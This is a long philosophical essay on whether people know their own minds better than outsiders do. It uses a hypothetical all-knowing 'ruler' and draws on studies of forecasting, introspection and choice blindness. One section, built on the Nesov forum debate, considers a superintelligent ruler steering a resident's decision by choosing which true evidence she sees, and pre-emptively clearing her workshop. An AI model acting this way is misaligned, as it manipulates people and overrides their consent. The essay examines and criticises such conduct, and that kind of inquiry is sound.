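If people work out part of their answer when someone asks, the answer should depend on what is on their minds. In 1983, the psychologists Norbert Schwarz and Gerald Clore telephoned people on sunny and rainy days. Those called on sunny days reported more satisfaction with their lives, unless the interviewer had first mentioned the weather. In 1988, Fritz Strack, Leonard Martin and Schwarz asked students how happy they were and how often they went on dates. The two answers had a correlation of −0.12 when the happiness question came first and 0.66 when the dating question came first.

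Later studies mostly found much smaller effects than these studies had, which made life satisfaction look less like something people invent on the spot. Richard Lucas and Nicole Lawless (2013) compared the answers of more than a million Americans with the weather on the day of the interview and found almost no connection. Stevie Yap and colleagues (2017) ran nine more tests of mood's influence and usually found little or none. Ulrich Schimmack and Shigehiro Oishi (2005) combined studies of question order and found that the typical effect was also small.

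In one exception, the economist Angus Deaton found that Americans rated their lives about 0.6 points lower, on a scale from 0 to 10, when a polling company had just asked them about politics. So the ruler shouldn't rely on a single answer, but it also can't dismiss the resident's discontent as an effect of the weather.

Even a real effect of question order wouldn't always show that the answer was wrong. If the ruler asks her about her old neighbours and she then rates her life lower, the question may have made her exaggerate their importance, or it may have reminded her of something she really cares about. The best way to find out is probably to let her think for longer and ask again.

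### Asking a stranger

People are often bad at predicting how they will feel. Psychologists call these predictions affective forecasts. Walsh and Ayton (2009), in *My Imagination Versus Your Feelings*, review studies in which people expected an event to affect them more strongly, and for longer, than it did. The events included winning a football match, losing an election and failing a driving test. One explanation is that people think only about the event and forget that the rest of their lives will go on. Another is that they don't foresee how quickly they will get used to it.

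People also don't learn much from such mistakes, partly because they misremember their forecasts. Researchers found that after events such as a presidential election and a Super Bowl defeat, people remembered their forecasts as closer to what they felt than the forecasts had been.

Gilbert and colleagues (2009), in *The surprising power of neighborly advice*, tested whether knowing how much someone else enjoyed an experience helps people predict their own enjoyment. They asked 25 women to predict how much they would enjoy a five-minute speed date. Some saw the man's profile and photograph before predicting, while others saw only how much a woman they didn't know had enjoyed her date with him. Everyone received the missing information before the date, so they all met the man knowing the same things. According to National Geographic's *To predict what will make you happy, ask a stranger*, seeing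 the other woman's rating halved the prediction error. Even so, 75% of the women thought the profile would have led to the better prediction.

In the second experiment, 88 students wrote a story that would supposedly reveal their personality type, and all of them were then told they belonged to an unflattering type. Students who had predicted their reaction from one other student's feelings made 63% smaller errors than those who had read descriptions of the types.

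These were small studies of brief events, and results from a five-minute date may not apply to a decision like moving house. Each woman also made her own forecast, either from a description of the man or from another woman's rating, so the studies didn't directly compare an outsider's forecast with the person's own. But a ruler could use such ratings too, and would be much less likely to ignore them. *Affective Forecasting and Substantial Self-Knowledge* discusses a kind of self-knowledge that people gain slowly and from evidence, and that others may have more of. Knowledge of what will make one happy seems to be of this kind.

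In the dating study, a forecast counted as wrong if it differed from what the woman said after the date. So the study is evidence against people's authority over their future feelings only if we accept their authority over their present ones. If the resident predicts that she will be miserable next year and the ruler predicts that she won't, we would normally find out who was right by asking her next year. Haybron's argument complicates this, since the resident could be wrong about her mood then too, but the ruler would need other evidence of that.

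### Lives that look worse from outside

The same errors lead outsiders to underrate lives they have never lived. In one of Walsh and Ayton's studies, 591 people imagined living for a year with a chronic illness. Some read a description of kidney disease and dialysis, which can take four hours on a machine, three days a week. Others read only that ten people with the condition had rated their happiness at an average of 6.5 on a scale from 1 to 9. A third group received both. People who read only the description predicted the least happiness. Those who saw only the patients' rating predicted the most, but still less than 6.5. Ten patients are too few to give a reliable average, so the more important result is that people readily discounted it.

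The gap is larger for serious disability. In 1994, Kenneth Gerhart and colleagues asked emergency medical staff to imagine having a severe spinal cord injury. Only 18% thought they would be glad to be alive, while 92% of people who had such injuries were glad. Gary Albrecht and Patrick Devlieger (1999) interviewed 153 people with disabilities, and more than half of those whose disabilities were serious and persistent described their quality of life as good or excellent.

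Critics suspect that some of these people have lowered their standards, so that a 7 from someone who can't walk means less than a 7 from someone who can. This is Sumner's worry about the beggar again, and a single rating can't rule it out. But Jason Riis and colleagues (2005) asked 49 dialysis patients and 49 similar healthy people to report their mood many times over a week, and the two groups' moods hardly differed. Such reports don't depend on memory or on anyone's idea of a good life, so they suggest that the patients' moods, at least, were better than outsiders assume. The survey of spinal injuries also left out people who had died, but that alone could hardly explain the difference between 18% and 92%.

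The emergency staff knew more medicine than their patients and had seen many people just after an accident, but they hadn't seen those people's everyday lives five years later. A ruler that learned about disability from hospital records would probably make the same mistake, and the people living with the disability are the ones who could correct it.

But this argument doesn't always favour the person who objects. A healthy woman who predicts how she would cope with dialysis is also judging a life she hasn't lived. The resident was in a similar position before the move, and to some extent she still is when she predicts how she will feel in ten years.

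### Experiences that nobody can value in advance

The American philosopher L. A. Paul argues that for some experiences the problem goes deeper than bad forecasting. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), Paul discusses experiences that teach people something they couldn't have learned in any other way, such as having a first child. Friedman (2015), in *Epistemically Transformative Experience*, sets out the argument in steps:

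1. A person chooses rationally only if she has some information about the outcomes on which to base her preferences.
2. When people choose between experiences, they normally get this information by imagining what each would be like for them.
3. Nobody can properly imagine an experience of an entirely new kind.
4. So people can't choose such experiences rationally in the normal way.
5. They could rely on other people's testimony instead, but then the choice would be inauthentic, because it wouldn't come from their own point of view.

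Friedman doubts that people need to know exactly how an experience feels to have a preference about it. People who have never been mauled by a shark can still prefer not to be, and we don't take seriously the slight possibility that someone would find it ecstatic. Prospective parents also often have a lot of evidence, because they know other parents, have looked after children and know roughly what a child costs. Friedman also finds it hard to see why a woman who has wanted a child for years would be choosing inauthentically if she acted on that wish without first imagining motherhood in detail.

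Villiger (2026) argues in *AI-assisted rational decision-making* that even an AI with millions of parents' reports, which doesn't have to imagine parenthood, can't learn how a woman who has never been a parent would herself value it. Suppose that the AI has read her diary and knows how many baby videos she watches. To predict from these facts how she would value parenthood, it needs a generalisation, for example that people who watch more baby videos enjoy parenthood more, and that generalisation comes from other people. If the AI relies only on patterns in her own life, the values it finds are hers, but they aren't about parenthood, because she has never experienced it.

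This objection to the forecast's accuracy would also count against a doctor who expects a new drug to relieve a patient's headache because of how it affected other people, and we don't usually object to that. If people who resemble her in thousands of ways nearly all came to love parenthood, that is good evidence that she would too. A more practical difficulty is that people may use the same scale differently, so a parent's 7 may not mean the same level of satisfaction as her own 7 would. The prediction also depends on other people having already had the experience, so there would have been little evidence for predicting how satisfied the first people to live in space would be.

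Villiger's other point is that parenthood may change what a person values. This is harder to answer, and it applies even to a perfect forecast. Someone who now loves parties may later prefer quiet evenings at home and be glad of the change. She could learn from a predictor that this will happen, but not whether she should choose by her current values or by those she would have as a parent.

Moving to higher ground is less dramatic than having a child. The ruler could ask residents of other relocated towns how they feel about the move now, and it would probably make better forecasts than she did while she was packing. But she has since lived in the new rooms for a few weeks and knows from experience what she could previously only imagine. Her complaint is therefore evidence about how accurate the ruler's forecast is.

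### "You'll be happy here in a year"

The ruler might answer her complaint by saying that most people like her are satisfied within a year. Given the evidence about forecasting, it may well be right, even if she is sure she will never be satisfied. But she said she isn't content now, and the forecast doesn't contradict that. If she will take a year to adjust, she will be discontented during that year, and the ruler has to count that against the move.

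It also matters how she becomes satisfied. She may get used to the stairs and make friends on the new estate, so that her life there meets the standards she already has. In that case she was wrong about the future, and she would probably admit it. Or she may stop caring about the river and the people who lived beside it. Either way, she might rate her life 8 out of 10 next year, and the ruler could have predicted that 8. But if she has stopped caring, next year's rating won't show that she was mistaken this year. She could foresee the change herself and still object to it, as people sometimes dread becoming someone who no longer minds.

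## Commitment: deciding what one values and predicting it

It is up to the resident whether she intends to keep the workshop, but her satisfaction is only partly up to her, and her back pain isn't. Some philosophers think this gives people an authority over their intentions and values that depends little on how well they observe themselves. If so, a ruler that observes the resident better than she observes herself doesn't challenge that authority.

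### Making up one's mind

The best-known defender of this view is the philosopher Richard Moran. *Precis of Authority and Estrangement* (Moran 2004), a summary of his book, distinguishes theoretical questions about one's own mind from deliberative ones. Suppose a woman walks into her kitchen, forgets why, and asks herself what she was about to do. This is a theoretical question, and she answers it by discovering an intention she already had. If she then asks what she is going to do now, the question is deliberative, and she answers it by deciding. Her husband may be better able to answer the theoretical question, because he heard her mention scissors. He may also guess that she will now make tea, but even a correct guess doesn't settle the deliberative question.

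Moran wants to explain why people can say what they believe or intend without any evidence about themselves, and why others trust such statements more for that reason, not less. Moran's *Replies to Heal, Reginster, Wilson, and Lear* (2004) gives most of the argument:

1. To say whether she believes the river will flood, the resident can use Evans's transparency method and think about the river.
2. This looks like a mistake, because the river and her mind are different things.
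3. It isn't a mistake if her reasons for expecting a flood determine whether she believes there will be one.
4. People couldn't reason about what to believe or do unless they were entitled to assume that their reasons determine what they believe or intend.
5. So she can say what she believes or intends on the strength of her reasons alone. Nobody else can do this for her, because nobody else's reasoning settles what she thinks.

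The fourth step is the weakest. A climber who has to cross a snow bridge must act as if it will hold, but it may still collapse. Moran accepts that people have this authority only as far as their reasons determine their attitudes, and calls the capacity "partial, fragile, and imperfect". The philosopher Jane Heal objected that factors beyond our control form our minds to a considerable extent. Moran agrees that people acquire most of their beliefs without deliberating, and claims only that they can sometimes reach a conclusion because of the reasons for it. That is hard to deny, but whether the resident's reasons determine a particular intention is then partly a question of fact, and the ruler might know the answer better than she does.

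In *The Moral Development of First-Person Authority*, McGeer retells a thought experiment that Moran uses to show that accuracy isn't the main point. A woman perceives everything in her own mind without error but can't affect any of it, as if she were a telepath reading a stranger's mind. She knows herself perfectly, yet something is badly wrong with her. Moran concludes that a person's first-person authority may mean that "it is his business what he thinks about something", rather than that he always knows best what he thinks. A ruler that predicted perfectly would be in the telepath's position. On this view, the resident would keep her authority over her intentions even if the ruler knew all of them, so her authority gives the ruler no new information.

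Moran believes his account also covers desires. Webber (2016), in *Knowing One's Own Desires*, replies that it can do so only if people already have some other way of knowing what they desire. The resident can decide to give up the workshop because of the floods, but she may still miss the river, however good her reasons.

### Control without knowledge

Even for intentions, deciding them may not explain how people know them. Gertler, in *Self-Knowledge and Rational Agency*, points out that knowledge normally requires a belief to depend on what it is about. A woman knows where her dog is only if her belief depends on where it is. With agency, what happens depends on the person instead. If she shuts the dog in the garden, she controls where it is put, but if she didn't check the gate, she may not know where it is now.

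Moran answers that the right to rely on one's reasons is also a right to the conclusions one draws from them about oneself. Gertler thinks that ordinary evidence about oneself is enough, and that philosophers can separately explain what is special about agency. In her example, two jurors know they believe the defendant is guilty, then review the case and realise that the evidence is weak. One stops believing in his guilt at once. The other can't help thinking of him as guilty, and gets rid of the belief only by repeatedly picturing him asleep in bed at the time of the crime. Both give up the belief because the evidence is weak, but only the first can do so directly.

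Gertler compares this to the case of a marine who lost an arm in Afghanistan. Before his injury, he could salute an officer without thinking about how to do it. While learning to use a robotic arm, he has to think about flexing a biceps that no longer exists.

This kind of direct control doesn't require a special way of knowing one's own mind. The juror who dropped her belief at once could have found out about it just by noticing it. If Gertler is right, the ruler may know the resident's intention as well as she does, or better, but it can't revise that intention as she can. Suppose the ruler learns that the spring supplying the workshop is about to dry up. If the resident learned this, she could change her plan because of it, but the ruler has to tell her or change her mind by some indirect method, as the other juror changed his own.

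### Living up to a commitment

The philosopher Akeel Bilgrami tried to show that people must know their commitments because of what a commitment is. In a passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he says that having a commitment means we should be prepared to criticise ourselves when we fail to live up to it, and to try to do better. He thinks nobody can be prepared to do this without believing that she has the commitment. On his view, if the resident is committed to keeping the workshop, she must believe that she is.

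This claim seems too strong. A man may not realize he was committed to phoning his brother every birthday until he forgets one and is surprised by how ashamed he feels. Bilgrami could reply that the man had no commitment until then, but this would make his claim true by definition.

Even if Bilgrami is right, people could still believe they have commitments they don't have. The resident might sincerely say she is committed to the workshop, but shrug if she let it close. By Bilgrami's test, she was never committed to it, and a ruler that had predicted the shrug would have known this before she did. The test concerns how she would react in a situation that hasn't happened yet, which is the sort of thing a good predictor can find out.

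McGeer thinks people know their own minds partly because they make what they say about themselves true. In an earlier paper, she says people can be excellent "predictors" of their own behaviour because they can make their predictions come true. When the resident says she intends to keep the workshop, her family and customers know what to expect, and she has a new reason to keep it, so she may open it on a freezing morning partly because she said she would.

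Moran and McGeer disagree about what this should involve. According to Moran, when someone's reasoning works as it should, she adopts its conclusion without having to do anything further. If she needs training, drugs or the help of friends to produce an attitude, she has only inflicted it on herself. McGeer thinks this ideal doesn't suit humans. A trainee pilot may know that she should trust her instruments, yet find it hard to ignore her gut under stress. She would be wise to rely on warning buzzers or an attentive co-pilot.

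McGeer also uses an example from George Eliot's novel *Middlemarch*. The vicar Farebrother secretly loves Mary Garth, but has resolved to help Fred Vincy, who hopes to marry her. When Fred starts gambling again, Farebrother is tempted to let him ruin his chances. He protects his resolution by telling Fred about the temptation. The example makes it plausible that a person can keep a commitment better by predicting his own weakness, though a fictional case can't show how often people succeed at this.

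An obvious objection is that people often fail to do what they say they will. McGeer answers that first-person authority doesn't require a perfect record. Someone whose actions don't match her words can apologise, explain herself, take back what she said or change how she acts. This is convincing for occasional failures. But if the resident had already announced and abandoned five businesses, with a sincere apology each time, her customers would be foolish to rely on the sixth announcement. They might learn from it what she intended, but the ruler's forecast would better predict what she would do.

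### Preferences that don't exist yet

If the ruler can predict both what people will decide and whether they will stick to it, it isn't obvious what the ruler still needs to learn from them. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, the economist Friedrich Hayek (1945) argued for listening to people because knowledge is scattered among them. He wrote that central planners lack "the knowledge of the particular circumstances of time and place", such as knowing of a machine that isn't fully used or a stock of goods that could help during a shortage. Statistics leave out such facts because they lump together things that differ in location and quality.

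Hayek thought prices solve much of this problem. If tin becomes scarce, its price rises, and people use less of it without needing to know why. The resident also has the kind of knowledge Hayek described. She knows which customers would walk up the hill to a new workshop and which of her tools rust in damp weather.

But a sufficiently capable ruler could collect these facts. Hayek says that a single mind can never have the relevant data, yet later grants that it is "just conceptually possible" that a single mind with all the information could find the solution that prices bring about. This concession hardly mattered in 1945, because planners had to rely on statistics and reports, but it matters a great deal if the ruler can observe every workshop in town. Hayek also says that only individuals know how important their ends are to them, but he doesn't explain why a ruler couldn't find this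 out too.

Another economist, James Buchanan, made a stronger claim in *Order Defined in the Process of its Emergence* (1982). He criticised economists who think that an all-knowing designer could reproduce the results of a market. The designer would need to know everyone's utility function, which describes how much a person values each possible outcome. Buchanan argued that people don't have fully determined utility functions before they choose. Their preferences form as they choose, so they don't know beforehand what they will choose. He concluded that the designer logically cannot know either, unless people lack free will.

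People plausibly sometimes form preferences by choosing. In *Uncomfortable Decisions* (Bloom and Paul, 2022), L. A. Paul gives the example of someone choosing whether to become a dentist or a pianist. Whichever she chooses, the work will change her, and she will be glad she didn't choose the other. As a dentist, she might rate her happiness at +4. As a pianist, she might rate it at only +2 but insist that a life of music is far more satisfying. She may not yet have a preference that settles which of these future selves to trust.

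But Buchanan's conclusion doesn't follow. Nobody can consult a preference that doesn't exist yet, but someone may be able to predict it, as forecasters predict tomorrow's weather. The ruler might also know what the resident will choose even if she doesn't. A child at an ice-cream counter may have no idea what he will pick, while his mother knows it will be chocolate. If the ruler understood how the resident forms her preferences, it could predict the preference and use it in its plans.

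Buchanan's argument therefore depends on the exception he makes for people without free will. If a free choice is one that nothing settles in advance, nobody can be certain what a free person will choose. But many philosophers think a choice can be both free and predictable. We may be sure an honest friend will return a lost wallet, and she seems no less free for it. Even if Buchanan is right about freedom, the ruler might still be able to say there is a 99% chance the resident will keep the workshop.

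Buchanan also says his point comes down to the difference between judging an outcome and judging the process that led to it. This part of his view holds even if the ruler can predict choices perfectly. Suppose the ruler foresees that after a month of bargaining, the resident would trade her workshop for a larger one uphill, and makes the exchange without asking her. She gets the workshop she would have bargained for, but she never agreed to the trade. If that is a good objection, it concerns her consent rather than any gap in the ruler's information.

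### Telling her the forecast

The ruler's forecast might also stop being true once the resident hears it. The physicist and neuroscientist Donald MacKay gave an argument for this in 1960. Suppose her brain is completely deterministic and the ruler has a full description of it, from which the ruler can work out what she will do. Her beliefs depend on the state of her brain, so if she came to believe the description, her brain would change and the description would no longer be accurate.

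The ruler could prepare another description that accounts for the effect of her believing it. But this one would be correct only if she did believe it, so she wouldn't be wrong to reject it. MacKay concluded that there is no complete description of her brain that she would be right to accept and wrong to reject. In that sense, he thought, her choice is open from her own point of view until she makes it, even if an observer can predict it.

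MacKay's argument works best for a complete description of her brain. A forecast about a single action contains much less detail, and it may be true whether or not she believes it. It depends on how she would react to hearing it:

| How she reacts | If the ruler says she will keep the workshop | If the ruler says she will give it up | Forecasts that would come true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her mind is made up | She keeps it | She keeps it | Only that she will keep it |
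| She does the opposite of what she hears | She gives it up | She keeps it | Neither |
| She does whatever she hears | She keeps it | She gives it up | Both |

If her mind is made up, she would be right to believe that she will keep the workshop and wrong to deny it. If she always does the opposite of what the ruler says she will do, it can't tell her an accurate forecast, but it can write one down and keep it secret. If she does whatever the ruler says she will do, it can make either forecast come true by telling it to her.

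When a forecast is a quantity, the ruler can sometimes give an accurate one even to someone who partly resists it. Suppose she responds to a forecast of *h* hours of work a week by working 36 − *h*/2 hours. If the ruler predicts 20, she will work 26, and if it predicts 30, she will work 21. But if it predicts 24, she will work 24.

Scriven (1965) argued in *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior* that even secret predictions can fail. Suppose someone cares more about proving a prediction wrong than about which option she chooses, knows everything the predictor knows about her, and can do the same calculations. She can then work out the secret prediction and do something else. Scriven concluded that the predictor's information either implies a false prediction or implies none. More knowledge wouldn't help the predictor, as long as she had it too.

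In *Scriven on Human Unpredictability* (1966), David Lewis and Jane Shelby Richardson found that this argument assumes, without saying so, that the predictor and the person being predicted can both finish their calculations. They explain that the predictor has to work out what the other person will do, which includes her attempt to work out the prediction, and she in turn has to repeat the predictor's calculation. The more calculation one of them does, the more the other needs to do. Either of them could in principle have enough computing power to finish against any given opponent, but it doesn't follow that both could finish against each other. If only the predictor finishes, the prediction is correct, but if the predictor doesn't finish, it can only guess. Unlimited time doesn't help, because they might both go on calculating forever.

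Lewis and Richardson accept that someone who hears a prediction can defy it. But an ordinary person can't repeat a superintelligence's calculations, so the resident couldn't use Scriven's method against a secret forecast. She could let a random device decide, as Scriven suggests for people who can't work out the prediction, and this would reduce the ruler's chance of being right to one half. But she would then be leaving the workshop's fate to chance rather than committing herself to it.

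Most people aren't determined to prove forecasts wrong. A more realistic problem is what the resident should do if the ruler predicts that she will give up the workshop within two years, and she has good reason to believe it. If the forecast is based on her customers moving away, their leaving may be a good reason to close. But if it is based only on her habit of giving things up, that habit isn't a reason to give up this time.

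Moran discusses a similar case from the French philosopher Jean-Paul Sartre, in which a gambler has resolved to stop. If he consults his record to find out whether he will gamble tonight, he is treating his own decision as something to predict. Moran thinks the gambler can't consistently do this while seeing himself as the one who decides. But if he ignores his record, he may be deceiving himself. The resident could instead use the ruler's forecast as Farebrother used his knowledge of his own weakness, for example by taking on a partner who won't let her quit easily. If this works, the forecast will be false, unless it was about what she would do if nobody warned her.

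### Who decides when the ruler chooses what she hears

In a 2024 post on the forum LessWrong, *Superintelligence Can't Solve the Problem of Deciding What You'll Do*, Vladimir Nesov argued that a superintelligence can predict a person's decisions but can't make them for her. Everything people do already obeys the laws of physics, and they still decide what to do. Nesov thinks they would also still decide if a superintelligence simulated them.

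He compares this to an optimising compiler, which turns a programmer's source code into efficient machine code. The machine code may look nothing like the source code, but what it does still depends on what the source code means. Similarly, the ruler might work out the resident's decision more efficiently than her own brain does, but its answer is correct only if it matches what she would decide. If the ruler shows her a proof that she will give up the workshop, she can keep the workshop anyway, and then the proof was wrong. The proof becomes the reason for what she does only if she has a habit of obeying such proofs, which Nesov calls "no way to live".

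Nesov is right that predicting a decision doesn't transfer it to the predictor. But several commenters on his post object that the ruler could do more than predict. If it knows how the resident will respond to everything it might tell her, it can start from the decision it wants and work out what to say to get it. One commenter compares the ruler to someone who puts a kettle on a stove, who clearly controls whether the water boils even though she doesn't direct the heat through every part of it.

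Another commenter argues that even if the ruler had to show the resident a proof, it could look for one that she would act on once she saw it, as with the forecast of 24 hours. Such a proof may not exist, since none would work on someone who always did the opposite. But the ruler could usually avoid the problem by keeping the proof to itself and telling her whatever would persuade her.

Nesov replies that if the manipulation is strong enough, the person is in an important sense no longer there, so the result isn't her decision. One commenter asks what has disappeared. People who obey a cult leader can change their minds and leave, so it seems odd to say they were gone. Milder influence is also normal, as when someone seats two single friends next to each other at dinner. Nesov needs a way to tell which kinds of influence leave a person intact, and he suggests some concepts that might help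 but doesn't offer a worked-out test.

So the resident can make a decision herself while the ruler controls which decision she makes. Suppose the ruler can show her either a film of the last flood, after which 95% of people like her would give up their workshops, or letters from her oldest customers, after which 95% would keep them. Neither has to contain anything false. If she watches the film and gives up her workshop, the ruler learns little about how much she cares about it, since most people would have done the same. It learns much more if she refuses, unless it had already predicted her refusal.

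Nesov makes the related point in one of his replies that looking only at someone's response to one contrived input misses how she behaves as a whole. To find out what the resident values, the ruler has to consider what she would do in a wide range of circumstances, including ones it didn't choose to suit its plans.

### What she does by saying it

When the resident says she intends to keep her family's workshop, she may be reporting a decision she has already made, or she may be making up her mind as she speaks, in which case there was no earlier decision to report. Either way, her neighbours can learn from her statement what she has decided. A ruler that had predicted the decision already had this information.

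In both cases, her statement also allows her customers to place orders and her children to plan to work there, and all of them can reasonably complain if she closes without an explanation. The ruler may have foreseen this too, but foreseeing a commitment doesn't create it. For example, a bank can't demand mortgage repayments before a customer has signed, even if it is certain that the customer will sign.

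The ruler would be wrong to dismiss her statement just because it expects her to close the workshop within two years, since she wasn't making a forecast. Clearing the building now for the same reason would be even worse. *The Intercepted Self* (Schiller, Signorelli and Stamatiou, 2025) describes how AI assistants could increasingly "intercept" people's initiatives by anticipating them. By clearing the building, the ruler would do this to the resident. It would make its own forecast come true, and she would lose two years in which she might have kept the workshop or decided for herself to close it.

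If the ruler thinks the workshop is too dangerous, it can show her the evidence, and she can change her mind because of it. If she doesn't, the ruler may still have to close the building to stop her customers from drowning. But it would be overruling her decision, and it couldn't justify this by saying she was wrong about what she intended.

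## Where outsiders know a person better than she knows herself

Only the resident can decide whether to keep her workshop, but other people may know better than she does why she decided to keep it. Psychologists have found that people often give confident but wrong explanations for their own choices.

### Reasons people give for their choices

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes a study in which 52 passers-by judged which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. They said they chose it for its quality. Nobody mentioned its position, and when the interviewer asked about it, almost everyone denied that it had mattered.

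In another of their studies, students watched an interview with a teacher who had a European accent. The teacher behaved warmly in one version and coldly in the other. Most students who saw the cold version found the accent irritating and said this had made them like the teacher less. But the accent was essentially the same in both versions, so disliking the teacher had more likely made them dislike the accent.

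Nisbett and Wilson think people usually explain their choices by asking themselves what would plausibly make someone choose as they did. If so, strangers should be able to explain a choice about as well as the person who made it. Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested this by having women read a long job application in which five details varied, such as whether the applicant had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk. The women judged the applicant and then said how each detail had affected their judgements. They were very accurate about what affected their judgements of her intelligence (a correlation of 0.94 with the true effects), and strangers who had never seen the application did just as well (0.98). They were inaccurate about what affected how much they liked her (−0.31), and the strangers were no better. But a later reanalysis of the same data found clear signs that the women had some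 access to their own thinking.

Nisbett and Wilson admit that they looked for situations where they expected people to be wrong, though their own guesses about what would influence people turned out to be just as bad. They also admit that some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly. *Telling Just What We Know*, a 2025 reply to the stocking study, objects that sceptics confuse the causes of a decision process with the process itself, and that introspection is about the process. For example, a shopper might have compared the stockings from left to right and found that the last pair really seemed softer. She would then be right about how she decided, but still wrong if she thought she would have chosen the same pair in any position.

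In 1977, Nisbett and Wilson already accepted that people know their current sensations, and that they know their emotions, evaluations and plans better than observers do. In 2002, Wilson also accepted that people have privileged access to the causes of a response when the conscious self produced it, writing that "the Nisbett and Wilson argument was wrong about such cases" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). The stocking study therefore counts against people's knowledge of unconscious influences on them, but not against their knowledge of what they currently feel or think.

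People may make many everyday choices consciously enough to explain them well. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) asked people to make 100 choices between pairs of homes that differed in nine ways, such as size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic. The participants then rated how much each feature had mattered to them, and the researchers used a statistical model to estimate each feature's influence from the choices. The average correlation between the ratings and the estimates was 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes, and 0.57 in a similar study of films. Decision scientists who heard about the experiment with homes had predicted only 0.44.

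Some of this success was easy, because about half the people choosing homes relied on a single feature and only had to say which one. Excluding these people, the correlations were still 0.75 and 0.82. Morris and colleagues also showed each person's choices to someone else and paid these observers for accuracy. The observers did worse than the choosers, by 0.17 for homes and 0.25 for films.

People may be good at explaining their choices when they weigh a few clearly labelled features, but bad at it when the cause is something nobody regards as a reason, such as an item's position on a table. The participants also knew from the start that they should pay attention to how they chose, which shoppers rarely do. *Invisible Gorillas in the Mind* discusses how to test whether training in this kind of attention makes people's reports more accurate.

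The study supports a resident's claim to know herself better than her neighbours do, but it gives less support to the same claim against a ruler. The participants were more accurate than other people, but they couldn't have been more accurate than the statistical model, because Morris and colleagues used it to decide who was right. A ruler that had watched someone make 100 such choices could fit the same model.

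### Answers people never gave

Unlike the shoppers, who had chosen the stockings they praised, people in Johansson, Hall and colleagues' *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (2005) explained choices they hadn't made. The researchers showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women and asked which woman in each pair was more attractive. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the photograph the person had just rejected, and asked why they had chosen it. People noticed only 13% of the swaps at once, and no more than 26% even counting those who later said they had suspected something. The researchers call this choice blindness.

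Some people gave reasons that fitted only the photograph they had rejected. Others seemed to remember something of their real choice, and praised the smile of a woman who looked solemn. People explained the swapped choices as confidently and in as much detail as the real ones. But Vogel, Hall and colleagues (2024), in *The right face at the wrong place*, found that people confidently rejected an outcome they had wanted if they had reached it through a wrong action.

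Choice blindness affects moral opinions as well as rankings of strangers' faces, which few people care much about. Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, asked 160 people in a park how far they agreed with 12 moral statements. When the participants turned back to the first page to discuss their answers, a hidden slip of paper had reversed the meaning of two statements. Someone who had wanted to forbid the government from monitoring e-mail to fight crime now seemed to want to permit it. People corrected 47% of the reversals, and 69% of participants accepted at least one. They often argued coherently for the opposite of what they had said a few minutes earlier. They were more likely to notice a reversal if they had answered strongly, but they missed almost a third even when they had chosen the most extreme answer.

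Shortly before Sweden's 2010 general election, Hall, Strandberg and colleagues (2013), in *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong*, secretly altered 113 people's answers about policies such as petrol tax, so that the answers as a whole favoured the other side. People corrected only 22% of the altered answers that they had to explain, and 92% accepted a total score that put them in the opposite camp. When the researchers asked again how they would vote, 10% had switched firmly to the other side and another 19% had gone from supporting a side to being undecided. People in a control group with unaltered answers hardly changed their voting intentions. The researchers revealed the trick straight afterwards, so the study doesn't show whether any of these changes would have lasted until election day.

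In *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes* (2018), Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues secretly altered people's answers to political questions and waited a week before telling them. Participants corrected about half of the altered answers. When they answered the same questions a week later, their opinions had still shifted towards the false answers. The shift was considerably larger among people who had given arguments for those answers than among those who had only confirmed them. The researchers found this in an experiment with 140 people and again in one with 232.

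Votes may be harder to change than opinions about policy. *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions* (Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues, 2017) repeated the election study in Argentina. In face-to-face interviews, 56 people noticed 40% of the altered answers, but none of those who supported a candidate switched to the other. In an online version that about 3,100 people completed, participants noticed 45% of the altered answers. The researchers then told them that their views were closer to those of the candidate they opposed. About 5% changed their voting intention, compared with 3.9% of a control group, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

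The Argentines were also less confident about altered answers than about real ones, even when they didn't correct the alterations. Their lower confidence may be a trace of their original opinions. But the online alterations always put the answer near the middle of the scale, where people would probably feel less confident anyway.

### What choice blindness does to commitments

Someone who argues sincerely for a policy she rejected ten minutes ago may still have been committed to her first view, though it is natural to doubt it. She had good reason to trust the form in front of her, since people do tick wrong boxes, and those who noticed an altered answer nearly always assumed they had misread the question. Some of them may have given up a real opinion because they trusted a written record more than their own memory.

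Moran holds that a person has authority over what she thinks now because it is up to her what she thinks. Someone who argues herself into the altered opinion can therefore still know what she believes. She is wrong about what she answered and probably about what she used to think, and anyone with the original form knows better. Nisbett and Wilson describe a similar experiment in which students who wrote essays against their own opinions changed their minds, but then said they had held the new opinions a week earlier. So if the resident said she had always wanted to keep the workshop, the ruler could correct her, but that wouldn't show that she doesn't want to keep it now.

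The experiments are a bigger problem for the idea that people hold their commitments for reasons, because the participants found their reasons only after the experimenter had chosen the conclusion for them. If the ruler falsified the resident's old survey answers so that she appeared to have welcomed the move, she might defend the move and still lean towards it a week later. Her support would be sincere, but the ruler couldn't use it as evidence that the move suited her.

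Still, an answer on a survey is a weak commitment, and few people arrange their lives around their view on petrol tax. About half of the Swedes whose vote didn't shift said they had ignored the false score because of their ideological identity or how they had voted before. The resident opens her workshop every morning, and her customers and children rely on it. A slip of paper presumably wouldn't convince her that she had wanted to close it, though none of these experiments tested a commitment like that.

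### Traits and future behaviour

Other people can also know a person's character better than she does. In 2010, the psychologist Simine Vazire compared 165 people's ratings of their own traits with ratings by their friends and by strangers, using laboratory tests to check which were most accurate. People were the best judges of their own anxiety and self-esteem, but their friends were better judges of their intelligence and creativity. All three groups judged traits such as talkativeness about equally well. Vazire argued that friends can't easily see anxiety, and that people find it hard to be honest with themselves about traits that matter to their self-image.

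In 2015, Wu Youyou, Michal Kosinski and David Stillwell compared friends' judgements of personality with a computer's, using data from 86,220 people who had completed a personality questionnaire. The computer based its judgements on the pages people had "liked" on Facebook. Its judgements had a correlation of 0.56 with the questionnaires, compared with 0.49 for friends. With enough likes, it did about as well as a husband or wife.

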